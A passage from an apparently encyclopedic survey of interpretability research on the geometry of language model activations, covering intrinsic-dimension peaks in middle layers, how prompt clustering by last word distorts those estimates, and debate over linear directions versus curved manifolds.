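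The estimated dimension was in the tens and peaked in the middle layers, between about layer 7 and layer 20 in four of the models. The peak largely disappeared when the tokens were in random order. In Pythia, whose intermediate versions are public, the peak grew during training. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the peak marks the layers where a model first forms an abstract representation of the text.

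Later work found similar intrinsic dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values of 5 to 38 for widths of 768 to 4,096. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the peak in the middle layers and found a second, later one in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models.

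Schulte and Rügamer prove that a layer cannot raise the dimension of its input if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. This covers nearly all common layers, so the peak cannot be a rise in true dimension. They traced the rise in the estimates to a change in distances. In early layers, a prompt's near and far neighbours move away from it by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios between distances towards 1. For example, if the typical distances to the first and second neighbours go from 1 and 1.1 to 2 and 2.1, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate rises from about 7 to about 14. The estimates also closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. The peak is therefore better evidence for activations spreading into more directions than for a manifold unfolding or becoming simpler.

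The choice of text also affects the estimated dimension. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that prompts ending in nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prompts ending in prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But their sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 prompts per word, the preposition prompts had the higher dimension.

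This happens because activations cluster by the prompt's last word. If each word has m prompts and the farthest neighbour the estimator uses is the k-th, then for k below m it mostly measures variation within one word's cluster. Once k/2 reaches m, every neighbour it uses belongs to another word. With 10,000 prompts and k = 128, the change begins at about 78 different words. Osman and colleagues confirmed the predicted change at six values of k, from 16 to 512.

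This clustering weakened near the output. In the most varied samples, the share of neighbours with the same last word fell from almost 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4. In image classifiers, by contrast, neighbours come to share a class in late layers. A language model might be regrouping its prompts by the next word, but Osman and colleagues did not test this.

### Directions, circuits and manifolds

In May 2025, the blog post *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, based on Olah's 2014 essay, led to a discussion on Hacker News. Olah replied there that topology had been useful in places, but that after a decade of trying to understand networks, "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it." He said two other ideas had worked better: the *linear representation hypothesis*, that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and *circuits*, which the earlier essay *Zoom In* describes as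 sets of these directions, or features, connected by a network's weights.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire think that straight directions are not enough to describe a model's representations. Goodfire's *neural geometry* (2026), a series of posts, reports that moving activations along a curved manifold changes a model's behaviour more cleanly than adding a fixed vector. It also describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers by manipulating circular representations of them. In another Goodfire post, *the world inside neural networks*, a straight path between the activations for two positions of a simulated car passes through activations that garble the model's output. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise concludes, from experiments with numbers, that a purely linear description of representations is often inadequate.

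Some of the evidence for continuous manifolds depends on where researchers intervene. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that outputs change smoothly as one moves between concepts such as colours or temperatures. For days of the week, Gupta and colleagues got smooth changes only when they intervened close to the output, where activations translate almost directly into scores. With the same prompts, outputs changed in steps when they intervened at layer 2.

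Olah's remark does not reject manifolds. Olah co-wrote *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which first appeared five months later. Its explanation of line breaking depends on curvature, rotation and perpendicular subspaces, which are geometric properties that topology ignores.
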